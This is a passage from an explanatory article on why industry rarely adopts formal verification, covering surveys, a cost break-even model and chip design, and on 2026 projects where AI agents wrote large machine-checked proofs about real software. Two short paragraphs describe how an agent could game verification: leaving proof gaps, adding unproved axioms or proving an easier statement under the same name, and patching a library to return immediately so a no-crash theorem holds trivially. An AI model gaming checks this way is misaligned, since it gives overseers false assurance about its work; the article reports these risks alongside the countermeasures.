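Training, tools and fit with the development process therefore come up in all three surveys, and the agreement across different samples is hard to dismiss. It is less clear whether scaling up is an obstacle. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial tool for embedded software. Engineers write components in a language that resembles ordinary code, a model checker examines them automatically, and the tool generates C or C++. Four of the seven said the approach scales well, mainly because they could split a large component into smaller ones and check each in minutes. All seven thought formal methods shorten the time to market. But they found complex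 algorithms hard to express, and one said the main problem was knowing whether they were modelling the right thing.

Seven interviewees are too few for percentages to mean much, and the tool's vendor chose whom to put forward. Even so, five of the seven believed that one can assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of Garavel and colleagues' experts. Even among these satisfied users, most did not regard the methods as indispensable.

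### Proof maintenance and opaque tools

The surveys above cover every technique from model checking to interactive proof together. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) looked only at deductive verification, which they define to include both proof assistants and automatic verifiers such as Dafny. They interviewed 30 practitioners for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-one of the practitioners worked in universities or the public sector and nine in industry, although 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. Seventeen of the 30 had helped to build the tools they used.

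Expertise was again the most common complaint, raised by 19 of the 29 interviewees. But 12 mentioned proof maintenance, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents had rated the least difficult obstacle. The results may differ partly because many people in the earlier survey used techniques such as model checking, where a tool simply repeats its search after a change. Practitioners in that survey who used theorem proving were among the most likely to call maintenance tough. The seL4 team's records also support the 2025 interviewees' complaints about maintenance. Eight interviewees complained of unstable proofs, meaning that a small edit to one definition makes apparently unrelated proofs fail.

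The interviewees were ambivalent about automation. It spares them from writing out each proof step, but 16 worried about its speed and nine called the tools black boxes. An SMT solver with too many facts to consider may return only "unknown". Users respond by splitting proofs into pieces and hiding facts the solver doesn't need, which takes the expertise that automation was supposed to replace. Coblenz (2025) and three colleagues interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users and report that verifiers like Dafny remain rare in real projects because of the effort they take.

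There is also disagreement about when to verify code. Brugger and colleagues recommend starting early, because programmers can then shape the code to suit the proof. Their interviewees prefer to wait until the code has stopped changing, because every change may break something. A company can do both only if it knows early what the finished program will look like. Developers of a cryptographic library know this, but most product teams don't.

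### Engineers with no training in formal methods

These samples include few people who abandoned formal methods or never tried them. Other studies recruit similarly. For its survey, *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) approached students on a formal methods course, LinkedIn users who listed formal verification as a skill, contributors to Dafny and professionals in the researchers' own network.

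*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a report from the defence company BAE Systems, describes work with skilled C++ developers who had no formal methods training and whose software had strict safety requirements. The developers said at the outset that they had little interest in tools that would make them learn a new specification or annotation language, which ruled out proof assistants. Model checkers were of little use because much of the system had no models and no tool could derive them from C++. The team surveyed 13 open-source tools and tried several.

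Frama-Clang, a deductive verifier for C++, needed seven lines of annotation for a five-line function that adds up the numbers from 0 to 9. Those lines established only that the answer is greater than zero. The developers using it were irritated at having to add annotations to show that such a loop stops. They also found that they had nothing to formalise, because their documented requirements described the whole system and not what each function should do.

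Tools that need no annotations were more popular, but their results differed. On a short test file with several known memory errors, one formal tool reported nothing, another gave one warning, and IKOS, an abstract interpreter, gave 17 but missed a memory leak that a fourth tool caught. Across the codebase, the tools produced more than 160,000 detections, about 40,000 of them in library code. Reviewing the remaining 120,000 at five minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or nearly six person-years.

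This is one team's experience, and a careful choice of settings would probably have cut the warnings sharply. But it changes how to interpret the surveys. Specialists see engineers as lacking training, while these engineers saw training as a cost and were open to a new tool only if it clearly saved time and money.

### A break-even calculation

A company that cares only about its own costs should verify a component when

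> S + P + M < L + T

The left side is the cost of writing the specification (S), producing the proof (P), and maintaining both while the component is in use (M). On the right, L is the company's expected loss from bugs under its usual methods minus its expected loss with the proof, and T is the cost of the testing that the proof makes unnecessary.

Proving seL4 took roughly half a person-day per line of C. At that rate, P for a 10,000-line component is 5,000 person-days, or about 23 person-years of 220 working days. Assuming a specialist costs $200,000 a year, that comes to about $4.5 million. Suppose there is a 5% chance, over the component's life, that a serious bug gets past the company's usual checks and that a proof would have stopped it. Leaving S, M and T aside, the damage would have to reach about $90 million before the proof paid off.

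seL4's rate is high because the team was building its tools as it went. The table repeats the calculation with Klein and colleagues' estimate of 6 person-years for an experienced team to prove a similar kernel, and with a figure that Wayne gives for IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified Dafny code in 3.7 person-years.

| Source of the rate | Person-years for 10,000 lines | Cost of the proof | Damage at which it breaks even |
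|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, actual effort | 23 | $4.5 million | $90 million |
| IronFleet | 7.4 | $1.5 million | $30 million |
| seL4, estimate for a repeat | 6.9 | $1.4 million | $28 million |

Maintenance adds to the cost in all three rows. If upkeep costs a tenth of the original proof each year, it doubles the total cost over ten years. Eight of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed looked to AI to write specifications and proofs, and one thought it could change the balance of cost and benefit.

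The right side of the inequality is usually small. Outside regulated industries, T is small because a company that verifies one component still has to test the unverified code around it. L is small because proof should be compared with the next cheapest way of finding bugs. Wayne argues that getting from 90% correct to 99% is much easier than getting from 99% to 100%, and that most companies would do better to spend the money elsewhere. His example is Cleanroom, a discipline of careful documentation and exhaustive code review without any proofs, which reportedly leaves fewer than one bug per 1,000 lines in production. He advises scepticism about such figures. If this one is right, the 10,000-line component would ship with fewer than ten bugs, and at seL4's rate a proof would cost more than $450,000 for each bug it removed, which is far more than the damage most bugs do.

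The inequality fits the cases where companies did adopt formal methods. For cryptographic code, a published standard lowers S and M, and billions of users raise L. The inequality also fits what practitioners say. Of the 29 interviewed in 2025, 22 named the software's criticality as a main factor in whether verification is worthwhile, and eight named its number of users.

Only 27% of Garavel and colleagues' experts ticked cost as a limiting factor, which seems to count against cost as an explanation. In the same survey, 86% said that formal methods eventually repay their cost, but these experts had already paid for their own training, and only 15% said that the return is immediate. Several of the obstacles they ranked higher also cost money. A steep learning curve means spending money before the first proof, and a tool that doesn't fit the development process slows everyone who has to work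 around it. A more serious difficulty, raised in the experts' comments, is that nobody can clearly quantify the benefits, so a manager can know the price of a proof but has to guess at L.

### Why chip makers went further

If the inequality is right, formal methods should have been adopted sooner in industries where bugs cost more and proofs cost less, such as chip design. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel could not patch the circuit, so it offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million. A $4.5 million proof that prevents a loss of that size pays for itself even if the chance of the bug is only 1%. Intel went on to prove the arithmetic circuits of later processors correct, and formal checking became a normal part of chip design.

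Proofs about circuits also take less work. A circuit has a fixed number of memory cells, so a tool can often settle a question about it without a handwritten proof. The first commercial products needed hardly any specification. Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* traces them to the mid-1990s, when vendors began selling equivalence checkers. These tools compare two versions of a design, for example before and after optimisation, so the earlier version serves as the specification for the later one.

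When chip engineers do write properties, they mostly use SystemVerilog Assertions, a notation that belongs to their usual design language. It leads with 72%, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. BAE's C++ developers had no equivalent and did not want to learn a separate language.

"Routine" still needs qualifying. The same article puts formal property checking at 35% of chip designs and automatic formal checks at 32%. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of reported use to ready-made checks that a non-expert can run without writing properties. Ready-made checks have also spread faster, with Siemens (2019) reporting growth since 2012 of 9.2% a year for automatic checks and 5.4% for property checking. So even where bugs are very expensive, many engineers prefer tools that don't require them to write a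 specification.

Formal checking did not make chips right first time either. Surveys sponsored by Siemens, which sells verification tools, measure how often a project's first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. The success rate was 30–33% in most surveys from 2010 to 2020 and 14% in 2024, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and 5% by 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The organisers changed how they recruit respondents in 2024, so the long-term trend is less certain than the latest drop. They say the survey cannot identify a cause, but they point to chips that now combine many processors with software, security and power management. Logic errors are still a major reason for remaking a chip, but firmware, timing and power also contribute.

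We can't tell from chip design which side of the inequality matters more, because both sides favoured adoption. The example does weaken the idea that lack of training is the root cause. Chip engineers also had to learn formal tools, and their employers paid for the training because a mistake meant paying for a new production run.

### Unclear and changing requirements

A rival explanation is that most companies don't know exactly what their software should do, or change their minds too often to keep a proof up to date. The evidence for this is mixed. Only four of the 120 comments that Davis collected were about uncertain requirements. The nearest option in the 2020 expert survey, that development practices change too often and too quickly, attracted 8.5%, though it concerns ways of working more than requirements. But 11 of the 29 interviewees in 2025 said that verification is feasible only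 with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them. BAE's developers would have had to work out a specification for every function.

Wayne replies that rapid experiments with customers delay the value of a proof but don't remove it, because at some point the company knows what it wants to build. He adds that some requirements are clear from the first day, since no customer wants a program that crashes, leaks data or deletes their work. A specification such as "never read outside allocated memory" applies to every C program, even when the company's plans change.

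The second reply is strong, and it means that vague requirements cannot explain why companies don't at least prove the absence of crashes and memory errors. The effort involved can explain it, because proving even this narrow property requires either annotations or a long review of warnings, as BAE found. Languages such as Rust build the property into their type rules, which made it easy enough for ordinary programmers to achieve.

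The objection has more force for full functional correctness. In the inequality, vague requirements raise S and changing ones raise M. If a company rewrites a fifth of the 10,000-line component every year and has to redo the same share of the proof, it pays another $900,000 a year, and after five years it has paid for the whole proof again. This estimate is optimistic, because one small new feature in seL4 took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

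Nobody knows how to formalise some requirements. Wayne's example is a program that should tell parks from birds. You can show a person pictures of each, but nobody knows how to write the difference as a formula. Much of what users see and judge for themselves has the same problem, but the storage, access control and payment code underneath usually does not.

### Who pays for the bugs

L includes only the losses of the company that makes the decision. When a flaw in a product lets criminals into customers' systems, the customers bear most of the damage, and software licences commonly disclaim liability for it. Suppose a bug in the 10,000-line component has a 10% chance of costing customers $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so a $4.5 million proof would be worthwhile for the vendor and customers combined. But if the vendor would end up paying only a tenth of the damage, its own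 expected loss is $1 million, and skipping the proof saves it money.

Many of the adopters bear more of the losses from their own defects. Intel replaced its faulty chips at its own expense. Amazon runs the storage software it writes, so it loses revenue and customers in an outage. More than half of the experts in the 2020 survey agreed that many companies give too little attention to software quality and security, and one wrote that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development" while governments fail to enforce strict rules.

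Customers have little reason to pay extra for verified software if they can't tell a strong theorem about it from a weak one. Fifteen of the 29 practitioners interviewed in 2025 found it hard to discuss verification with people outside the field.

Weak demand probably also explains part of the shortage of tools and training, which specialists rank among the top obstacles. A better verifier benefits everyone who uses it, but the laboratory that builds it earns little money or academic credit. Students have little reason to learn a skill that few employers ask for, and half of the experts surveyed in 2020 thought that universities gave formal methods too little attention. Courses and better tools would make formal methods cheaper to use, but they would not give vendors a reason to prevent losses that fall on others.

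Regulation and contracts could push companies to adopt formal methods, but so far they have done so only weakly. Regulators were a minor motive for respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, well behind private interest. Gleirscher and Marmsoler think regulators could matter more if safety standards required formal methods instead of recommending them. Four of the suggestions Davis collected were that customers demand formal methods in new contracts.

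Legal risk can also discourage companies from relying on proof. Respondents in the same aerospace survey were unsure whether certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court. If something went wrong, a company that had replaced tests with a proof might have to explain the proof to a judge, without the familiar defence that it had tested its product in the customary way.

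## Can AI agents prove properties of real software?

The proof itself was usually the largest cost in the break-even calculation, and AI agents took over that part first. In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove that 239 test programs, which exercise 123 open-source libraries, never crash on any input below a certain size. In November Google DeepMind announced a proof, also written by AI agents, about code behind the Signal messenger. Nobody had written these libraries with a proof in mind. So agents can prove properties of real software, but each theorem covers less than a phrase like "verified library" suggests.

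### How an agent works with a proof checker

An agent proves a theorem in a proof assistant much as a person does. It writes a step, and the proof assistant either rejects it with an error message or accepts it and prints what is left to prove. The agent uses this output to write its next step. It can repeat this thousands of times, on goals that most people would find very tedious.

Take selection sort again. Suppose the agent starts without clause 3 of the invariant, that no element in the sorted part is larger than any element after it. It now has to show that another pass keeps the sorted part in order. The assistant prints something like this:

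```
known:     a[1] ≤ a[2] ≤ ... ≤ a[k]
known:     m is the smallest of a[k+1], ..., a[n]
to prove:  a[k] ≤ m
```

The agent tries the proof assistant's automatic arithmetic, which fails, and then a proof by cases, which leaves the same goal unproved. Neither known fact connects a[*k*] with *m*, so more attempts at the same goal are pointless. The agent adds the missing clause, and the old goal follows in one step. The proof assistant then requires a proof that the swap preserves the new clause.

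The loop depends on precise feedback. An SMT solver that returns "unknown" gives an agent much less information, which is probably one reason the largest projects of 2026 used Rocq or Lean.

Many of an agent's proof attempts are wrong, but they only waste computing time, because the proof assistant's kernel rejects every invalid proof, however convincing it reads, unless the kernel itself has a bug.

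An agent can still try to get around the checker. Proof assistants let users leave a gap in a proof to fill in later, or add an axiom without proving it. An agent trained to finish its task could use either feature, or prove an easier statement under the same name. To prevent this, engineers recheck the finished proof from scratch, list every axiom it relies on and compare its statement with a copy that the agent could not edit.

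A rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, and no general procedure can determine whether a goal has no proof or the agent just hasn't found one. But when the goal is about a program, the agent can look for an input that makes the goal false and run the program on it. If the program crashes, the failed proof has led the agent to a real bug.

### From single lemmas to whole programs

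In 2025 the research company Galois tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on interactive proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls the result "very surprising", since even experts find such proofs slow and error-prone. The agent completed many complex steps on its own, but it still needed an expert to manage the project and guide it through the whole formalisation.

Later that year, researchers tested agents on VeruSAGE, a set of 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had already verified with Verus. The best combination of model and agent completed more than 80% of them. The model might have memorized some of the human proofs, which were public, but the same combination also completed more than 90% of another set of tasks that human experts had not yet finished. In 2026, a system presented at the operating systems conference OSDI proved up to 77.6% of the theorems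 in a benchmark taken from seL4.

These percentages overstate how much of a verification project the agents could have done. In both benchmarks, people had already written the specification, shaped the code to suit the proof and split the argument into manageable lemmas. The seL4 benchmark also supplies the kernel's invariants, which took most of the original effort. The percentages also count every theorem equally, although the ones an agent fails to prove may be those that took people longest.

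By autumn 2026, agents were working without much of this help. The open-source libraries in Anthropic's project came with no invariants, no lemmas and no specification beyond their tests.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries. The developers of each library supply one or more harnesses, which are short programs that receive a block of bytes, pass it to the library and return. The fuzzer calls each harness repeatedly and watches for a crash. Each harness therefore amounts to a claim that no input makes it crash.

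Anthropic and Theorem turned that claim into a theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how their system, OSS-Verify, does it. OSS-Verify first compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler adds checks called sanitizers, which stop the program as soon as they detect an invalid memory access or an undefined operation. Without them, the program might carry on with corrupted data and still appear to finish normally. A tool then combines the compiled program with Theorem's mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. In words, it is:

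> for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout and every response that the modelled operating system can give, the program run on *x* exits normally

"Exits normally" rules out crashes, failed assertions and endless loops. Nobody writes any of this statement by hand. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible.

Lim and colleagues use a small invented library to show what such a proof has to establish. The harness opens a stream of *n* bytes and reads from it once into a buffer of 64 bytes. The library copies min(64, *n*) bytes, so the proof needs two facts about that copy:

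> min(64, *n*) ≤ *n*  (the copy does not read past the end of the input)
>
> min(64, *n*) ≤ 64  (the copy does not write past the end of the buffer)

Both hold for every *n*. A real library accesses memory in thousands of places, and a proof about machine code must also track registers and return addresses.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a typical proof has about 600,000. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

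Often the theorem was false because the library had a bug. Claude then patched the library, the system generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proved that instead. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that some had gone unnoticed for years. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because small inputs run faster. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

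Letting the agent change the program creates a loophole. A patch that made the library return immediately would satisfy "never crashes" for every input, just as the program that returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order". Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized the agent for patching and gave it extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited every patch. These measures discourage cheating but don't rule it out the way the kernel rules out false proofs, so the value of the theorems about patched libraries depends partly on the quality of the audit.

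Some of the theorems prove more than the absence of crashes. Many harnesses already test a higher-level property, for example by compressing the input, decompressing the result and stopping with an error if it differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails proves that compression loses no data, at least for inputs below 64 MB. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. That result is closer to functional correctness, and it was possible because a standard already existed, as with cryptography.

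### What the 239 proofs leave out

Lim and colleagues' small library has a bug that its proof does not catch. The read function is meant for repeated use, with each call continuing where the last one stopped. Before copying, it should limit the request to the number of bytes that remain, but it uses the total length of the stream. On a stream of 64 bytes, two reads of 40 bytes go like this:

| Read | Starting position | Limit applied | Correct limit | Bytes copied |
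|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 to 39 |
| Second | 40 | 64 | 24 | 40 to 79 |

The stream ends at byte 63, so the second read returns the next 16 bytes in memory. Heartbleed leaked secrets the same way. The harness reads only once, from position 0, where the stream's total length and remaining length are the same. The theorem about the harness is therefore true, but any program that reads the stream in pieces is still at risk.

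Lim and colleagues come from a group with a decade of work on fuzzing, and they promote a different kind of harness, so they have a reason to stress this weakness. But anyone can check their example by hand, and the weakness is general, because a harness fixes which functions it calls, in which order and with which settings. A library with several harnesses gets several theorems, each about one pattern of use. Calling the functions in random order would not solve the problem, because some orders are the caller's mistake, such as reading from a stream after closing it, and a crash there is not a bug in the library.

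The theorems also apply to a different build from the one most people use. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual C standard library on Linux, while the verified programs run on RISC-V with a simpler library called musl. Most bugs in C code would appear on either platform, so the proofs are good evidence about the usual builds, but some bugs depend on the platform. For example, a plain "char" in C is normally signed on x86 Linux and unsigned on RISC-V. If a program uses a byte with the value 200 as an index into a 256-entry table, the RISC-V build reads entry 200, but the x86 build treats the byte as −56 and reads memory before the start of the table. Many libraries also contain hand-optimised routines for x86 or Arm that a RISC-V build omits.

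Another difference is that released software normally runs without sanitizers. The sanitizers can also miss some errors, such as an access so far out of range that it lands inside another valid block of memory.

The proofs model each program as a single thread with a fixed memory budget, so they don't cover bugs that arise when several threads share data. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, and users benefit only after the developers accept the fix and users install it. The figure of 239 is not a success rate, because Anthropic also published specifications for targets that it could not prove. It published the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, so anyone can recheck them in Rocq.

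### Signal, from protocol to machine code

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced on 10 November, in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, that agents in DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. These proofs cover security guarantees. Proving only that Signal's code never crashes would establish little about its security, since a program that sent every message unencrypted could meet that requirement too.

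The Signal protocol lets two people set up a shared secret over a network that others can read, and then encrypts their messages with keys that keep changing. Researchers had studied its design for years, but a sound design doesn't guarantee a secure program, because the code can skip a check, reuse a key or accept a message it should reject. An ordinary proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler is correct, which Apple assumes for its post-quantum code. DeepMind's proof is about the compiled program for AArch64, the architecture of most phones, so a compiler bug that broke one of the proved guarantees would make the proof fail.

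Security proofs for encryption usually have a conditional form:

> if an attacker without the keys can learn something about a message, then the attacker can also break one of the underlying cryptographic operations

DeepMind's guarantees likewise depend on assumptions about the cryptography. Nobody knows how to remove these assumptions, because an unconditional proof that this kind of encryption is secure would also prove that P and NP are different, which is still an open problem. The assumptions are reasonable, since cryptographers have failed for decades to break the standard operations. If someone did break them, the theorem would still be true but would no longer guarantee security.

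*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that people decided what to prove and agents based on the Gemini Carbon model then produced the proofs. This took four weeks, and about 1% of the code needed human review. The proof is over three million lines of Lean according to DeepMind's summary, over six million according to Schock, and about 6.5 million according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The counts may cover different parts of the work, and a proof's length doesn't affect what it establishes.

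The nearest comparison is Project Everest, which never finished its proof of the secure web handshake. That protocol is more complicated, and Everest had wider aims. Even so, four weeks is remarkably short for a proof that covers both opening a session and exchanging messages.

DeepMind also tested whether its theorem distinguishes secure code from insecure code. It put two bugs that developers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code, and for each one AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. These proofs are much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove security, which might only mean that the agents had missed an idea. They also show that the specification has some content, because the faulty versions would have met one as empty as the Dafny tutorial's definition of "ordered". However, the test covers only two known bugs, so the specification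 could still allow other kinds of mistake.

The theorem covers only a harness that uses Signal's library, libsignal, for one-to-one sessions and messages. It does not cover group chats, the rest of the library, the app or the phone the app runs on. Someone who takes over the phone can read messages on the screen without breaking any encryption. As with the fuzz harnesses, the app could also call the library in ways the harness does not.

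### An x86 program from start to exit

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 worked on verifying binaries for x86, which is more common than RISC-V in the computers people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof of a complete run of a Linux program with glibc on a 64-bit x86 processor. Zellic and V12 began the project in mid-September 2026, using frontier models with expert guidance, and published this first result on 30 October.

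The x86 instruction set is much larger than RISC-V's, and glibc does far more than musl before a program's own code begins. A simple C program on x86 executes around ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its main function. The text-comparison routine that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it uses special instructions to compare many characters at once. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, which gives the proof fewer paths to cover.

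The theorem states that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. A run may also get stuck or crash during glibc's start-up, and in that case the theorem only limits what the program may do first, such as what it may write as output. The proof assumes:

- the exact processor model of the developers' test machine
- a Linux kernel that never refuses the program's requests for memory
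- no interference from other processes
- default settings for glibc

Like OSS-Verify, Zellic's model covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their libraries. The result covers one program rather than 123 libraries, so it shows that proofs on x86 are possible but not yet that they are routine. Leip expects later programs to reuse the model and the proofs about glibc, which would spread the work of producing them, much as a second kernel could have reused seL4's tools.

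### Proofs about a copy of Python

Another way to avoid the difficulty of machine code is to prove things about a copy of the program written in the proof assistant's own language. AWS did this with Cedar, and people wrote the copy. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 do it for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code.

The agent rewrites each C function in Lean, line by line, and runs both versions on tens of thousands of inputs. It attempts a proof only if the two versions agree. A second agent then reviews the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed this review, about 16% of the code that could be checked. The work included 18,898 theorems and lemmas in 613,318 lines of Lean.

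One of the functions calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. For a positive step, the C code computes

> 1 + (*hi* − 1 − *lo*) / *step*

in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. The choice matters at the extremes. From −2⁶³ up to 2⁶³ − 1 in steps of 1, the range has 2⁶⁴ − 1 numbers, which is too many for a signed 64-bit integer but fits in an unsigned one. A Lean copy that used ordinary whole numbers would give the right answer here for the wrong reason, and would hide any function in which the C code does overflow. The agent's copy therefore wraps around as the C code does, and the proof has to show that this never spoils the result. All the proofs about the function assume that the step is not 0, so some other part of CPython must make sure of that.

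The work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were minor, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Python's reference manual gives little detail on unusual cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching the dictionary for it. To prove a theorem, the agent had to work out what the code does in these cases too, and it found many of the bugs while doing so.

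The theorems are weaker than those about machine code, because only tests connect the Lean copy to the C program. If the copy differs from the original on an untested input, a theorem can be true of the copy and false of Python. The second agent's review reduces this risk, but a model can miss errors in review, as a human can.

### An operating system on eight processor cores

In some respects agents have gone further than the seL4 team did. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like system MIT developed for teaching. seL4's proofs cover one processor core and leave out the start-up code. The xv6 theorem begins with the machine switched off and covers eight cores, interrupts, disk transfers and power failures, in any possible order.

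The proof uses separation logic, which avoids some of the work that made seL4 expensive, because nobody has to prove separately that each function leaves the rest of memory intact. In this logic, P ∗ R means that memory divides into two separate parts, one of which satisfies P and the other R. Its central rule, the frame rule, is:

> if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

In separation logic, if code needs only the memory its precondition describes, anything true of the rest of memory is still true after the code runs. An agent can therefore prove a function correct by looking only at the data the function uses, which keeps each task small. Concurrent separation logic adds rules for data that several cores share.

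The project took 102 days. Agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of the Rocq development, including a specification and a proof for every function in the kernel. Tools generated the other 331,166 lines, mostly the official RISC-V model and the compiled kernel in a form that Rocq can read.

xv6 is a much easier target than a commercial kernel. Its developers wrote it for students to read, so it favours simple code over speed and has few features. The theorem also depends on a model of the hardware, and agents wrote some of that model too, including 4,535 lines describing the serial port, the interrupt controller and the disk. Rocq can check that the kernel works with the modelled disk, but not that a real disk behaves like the model. The researchers ran conformance tests that compare their model with a reference implementation. They also had Rocq list every definition on which the meaning of the main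 theorems depends, because a mistake in one of those could make a valid proof worthless.

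## Does AI make specifications cheaper?

When people wrote proofs by hand, the specification was a small part of the work. The seL4 team spent about nine times as long proving its kernel correct as designing and coding it. Now that agents write proofs, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Both work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but academics without one say much the same.

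AI makes specifications easier to write, but it helps much less with deciding what they should require and making sure they require it.

### Four tasks

Tolmach and Klaus take the example of a queue that several threads share. Specifying it involves four tasks, and AI's contribution to each is different:

| Task | Questions for the queue | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what is wanted | Must items leave in the order they arrived? May one thread hold up another? | Suggestions, but people decide |
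| State it in a formal language | Which formula relates the items put in to the items taken out? | Most of the drafting |
| Model the program and its surroundings | Which operations happen in one indivisible step? Can memory run out? | Drafts that need testing against the real system |
| Check that the formal text means what people intended | Would the formula reject a queue that loses items? | Test cases and criticism, but people still approve the text |

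### Deciding what is wanted

Writing a specification takes the least work when people have already established what the system should guarantee. Researchers had spent years doing this for the Signal protocol, and DeepMind's project partly built on earlier formal work done without AI, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Most cryptography also has published standards to work from.

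Where there is no standard, an AI model can propose properties. Newcomb and Ochoa's (2026) literature review, *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, describes an experiment in which Wu and Lee asked GPT-4 to write properties for models of systems with clocks. They recommend that developers first write their own list and then ask the AI what they have missed. That order makes sense because a developer who starts from the AI's list may never notice that it omits the most important property.

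Agents can also find bugs without a person first specifying what the code should do. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 formalise the code of one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of threads. People can agree that a race condition is a bug without a specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run finds bugs very effectively but doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because the model itself chose what "correct" meant.

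### How well models write formal statements

The best measurement of this task is in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models 164 short programming exercises, each with a description and a working program, and asked for a specification of each program in Rocq.

One exercise is to sort only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the rest where they are. For input *a* and output *b*, the specification that the researchers wrote has three conditions:

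> *b* contains the same elements as *a*, each the same number of times
>
> *b*[*i*] = *a*[*i*] for every position *i* that is not divisible by 3
>
> *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*] for all positions *i* < *j* that are divisible by 3

For the input 5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2, the right output is 2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5. A faulty program that sorts the whole list returns 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9. If a model left out the second condition, its specification would accept this wrong answer, because positions 0, 3 and 6 hold 2, 5 and 9, which are in order.

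The scoring method, called COINS, checks for such mistakes with concrete tests. It puts each test's input and output into the specification, and a model tries to prove the resulting statement in Rocq. A good specification should accept the correct outputs, which average about 756 per exercise, and reject ten wrong ones, which the researchers obtained by changing an operator in the correct program and running it. Proofs about one list are much easier than proofs about all lists, so the score should depend less on skill at proving.

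The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the exercises. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus passed on about 15%, and the weakest model on 1%. These scores look damning until one sees how the researchers' own specifications did with the same prover:

| Who wrote the 164 specifications | Accepted the first correct output | Accepted every correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 124 | 50 |
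| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 46 |

The prover completed all the tests for only 50 of the human specifications, even though experts had reviewed them. So 28% is close to the highest score anyone could have got, and it mostly reflects how bad models were at writing proofs in late 2025. Gemini's main handicap was that 36 of its specifications were not valid Rocq. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that the models usually identified the right behaviour but invented syntax to express it. Agents that can run Rocq and read its error messages have much less trouble with syntax.

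For all six models, every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed the test for wrong outputs. That test is weaker than it looks, because COINS tries to prove that a specification accepts a wrong output only if a model first judges that it does. If the model misjudges, a loose specification can pass. The exercises are also tiny, and the models could read a working program, which already determines the intended behavior. Writing and reviewing the 164 human specifications took several person-weeks, or roughly an hour each, so a model can save only a little work on each function this small.

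An earlier benchmark, CLEVER (2025), was much harder. A model had to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden human one, write a program and prove the program correct. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 0.621%, or about one problem in 160. A failure at any step counted against the model, so we can't tell from this figure whether the specifications were bad. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

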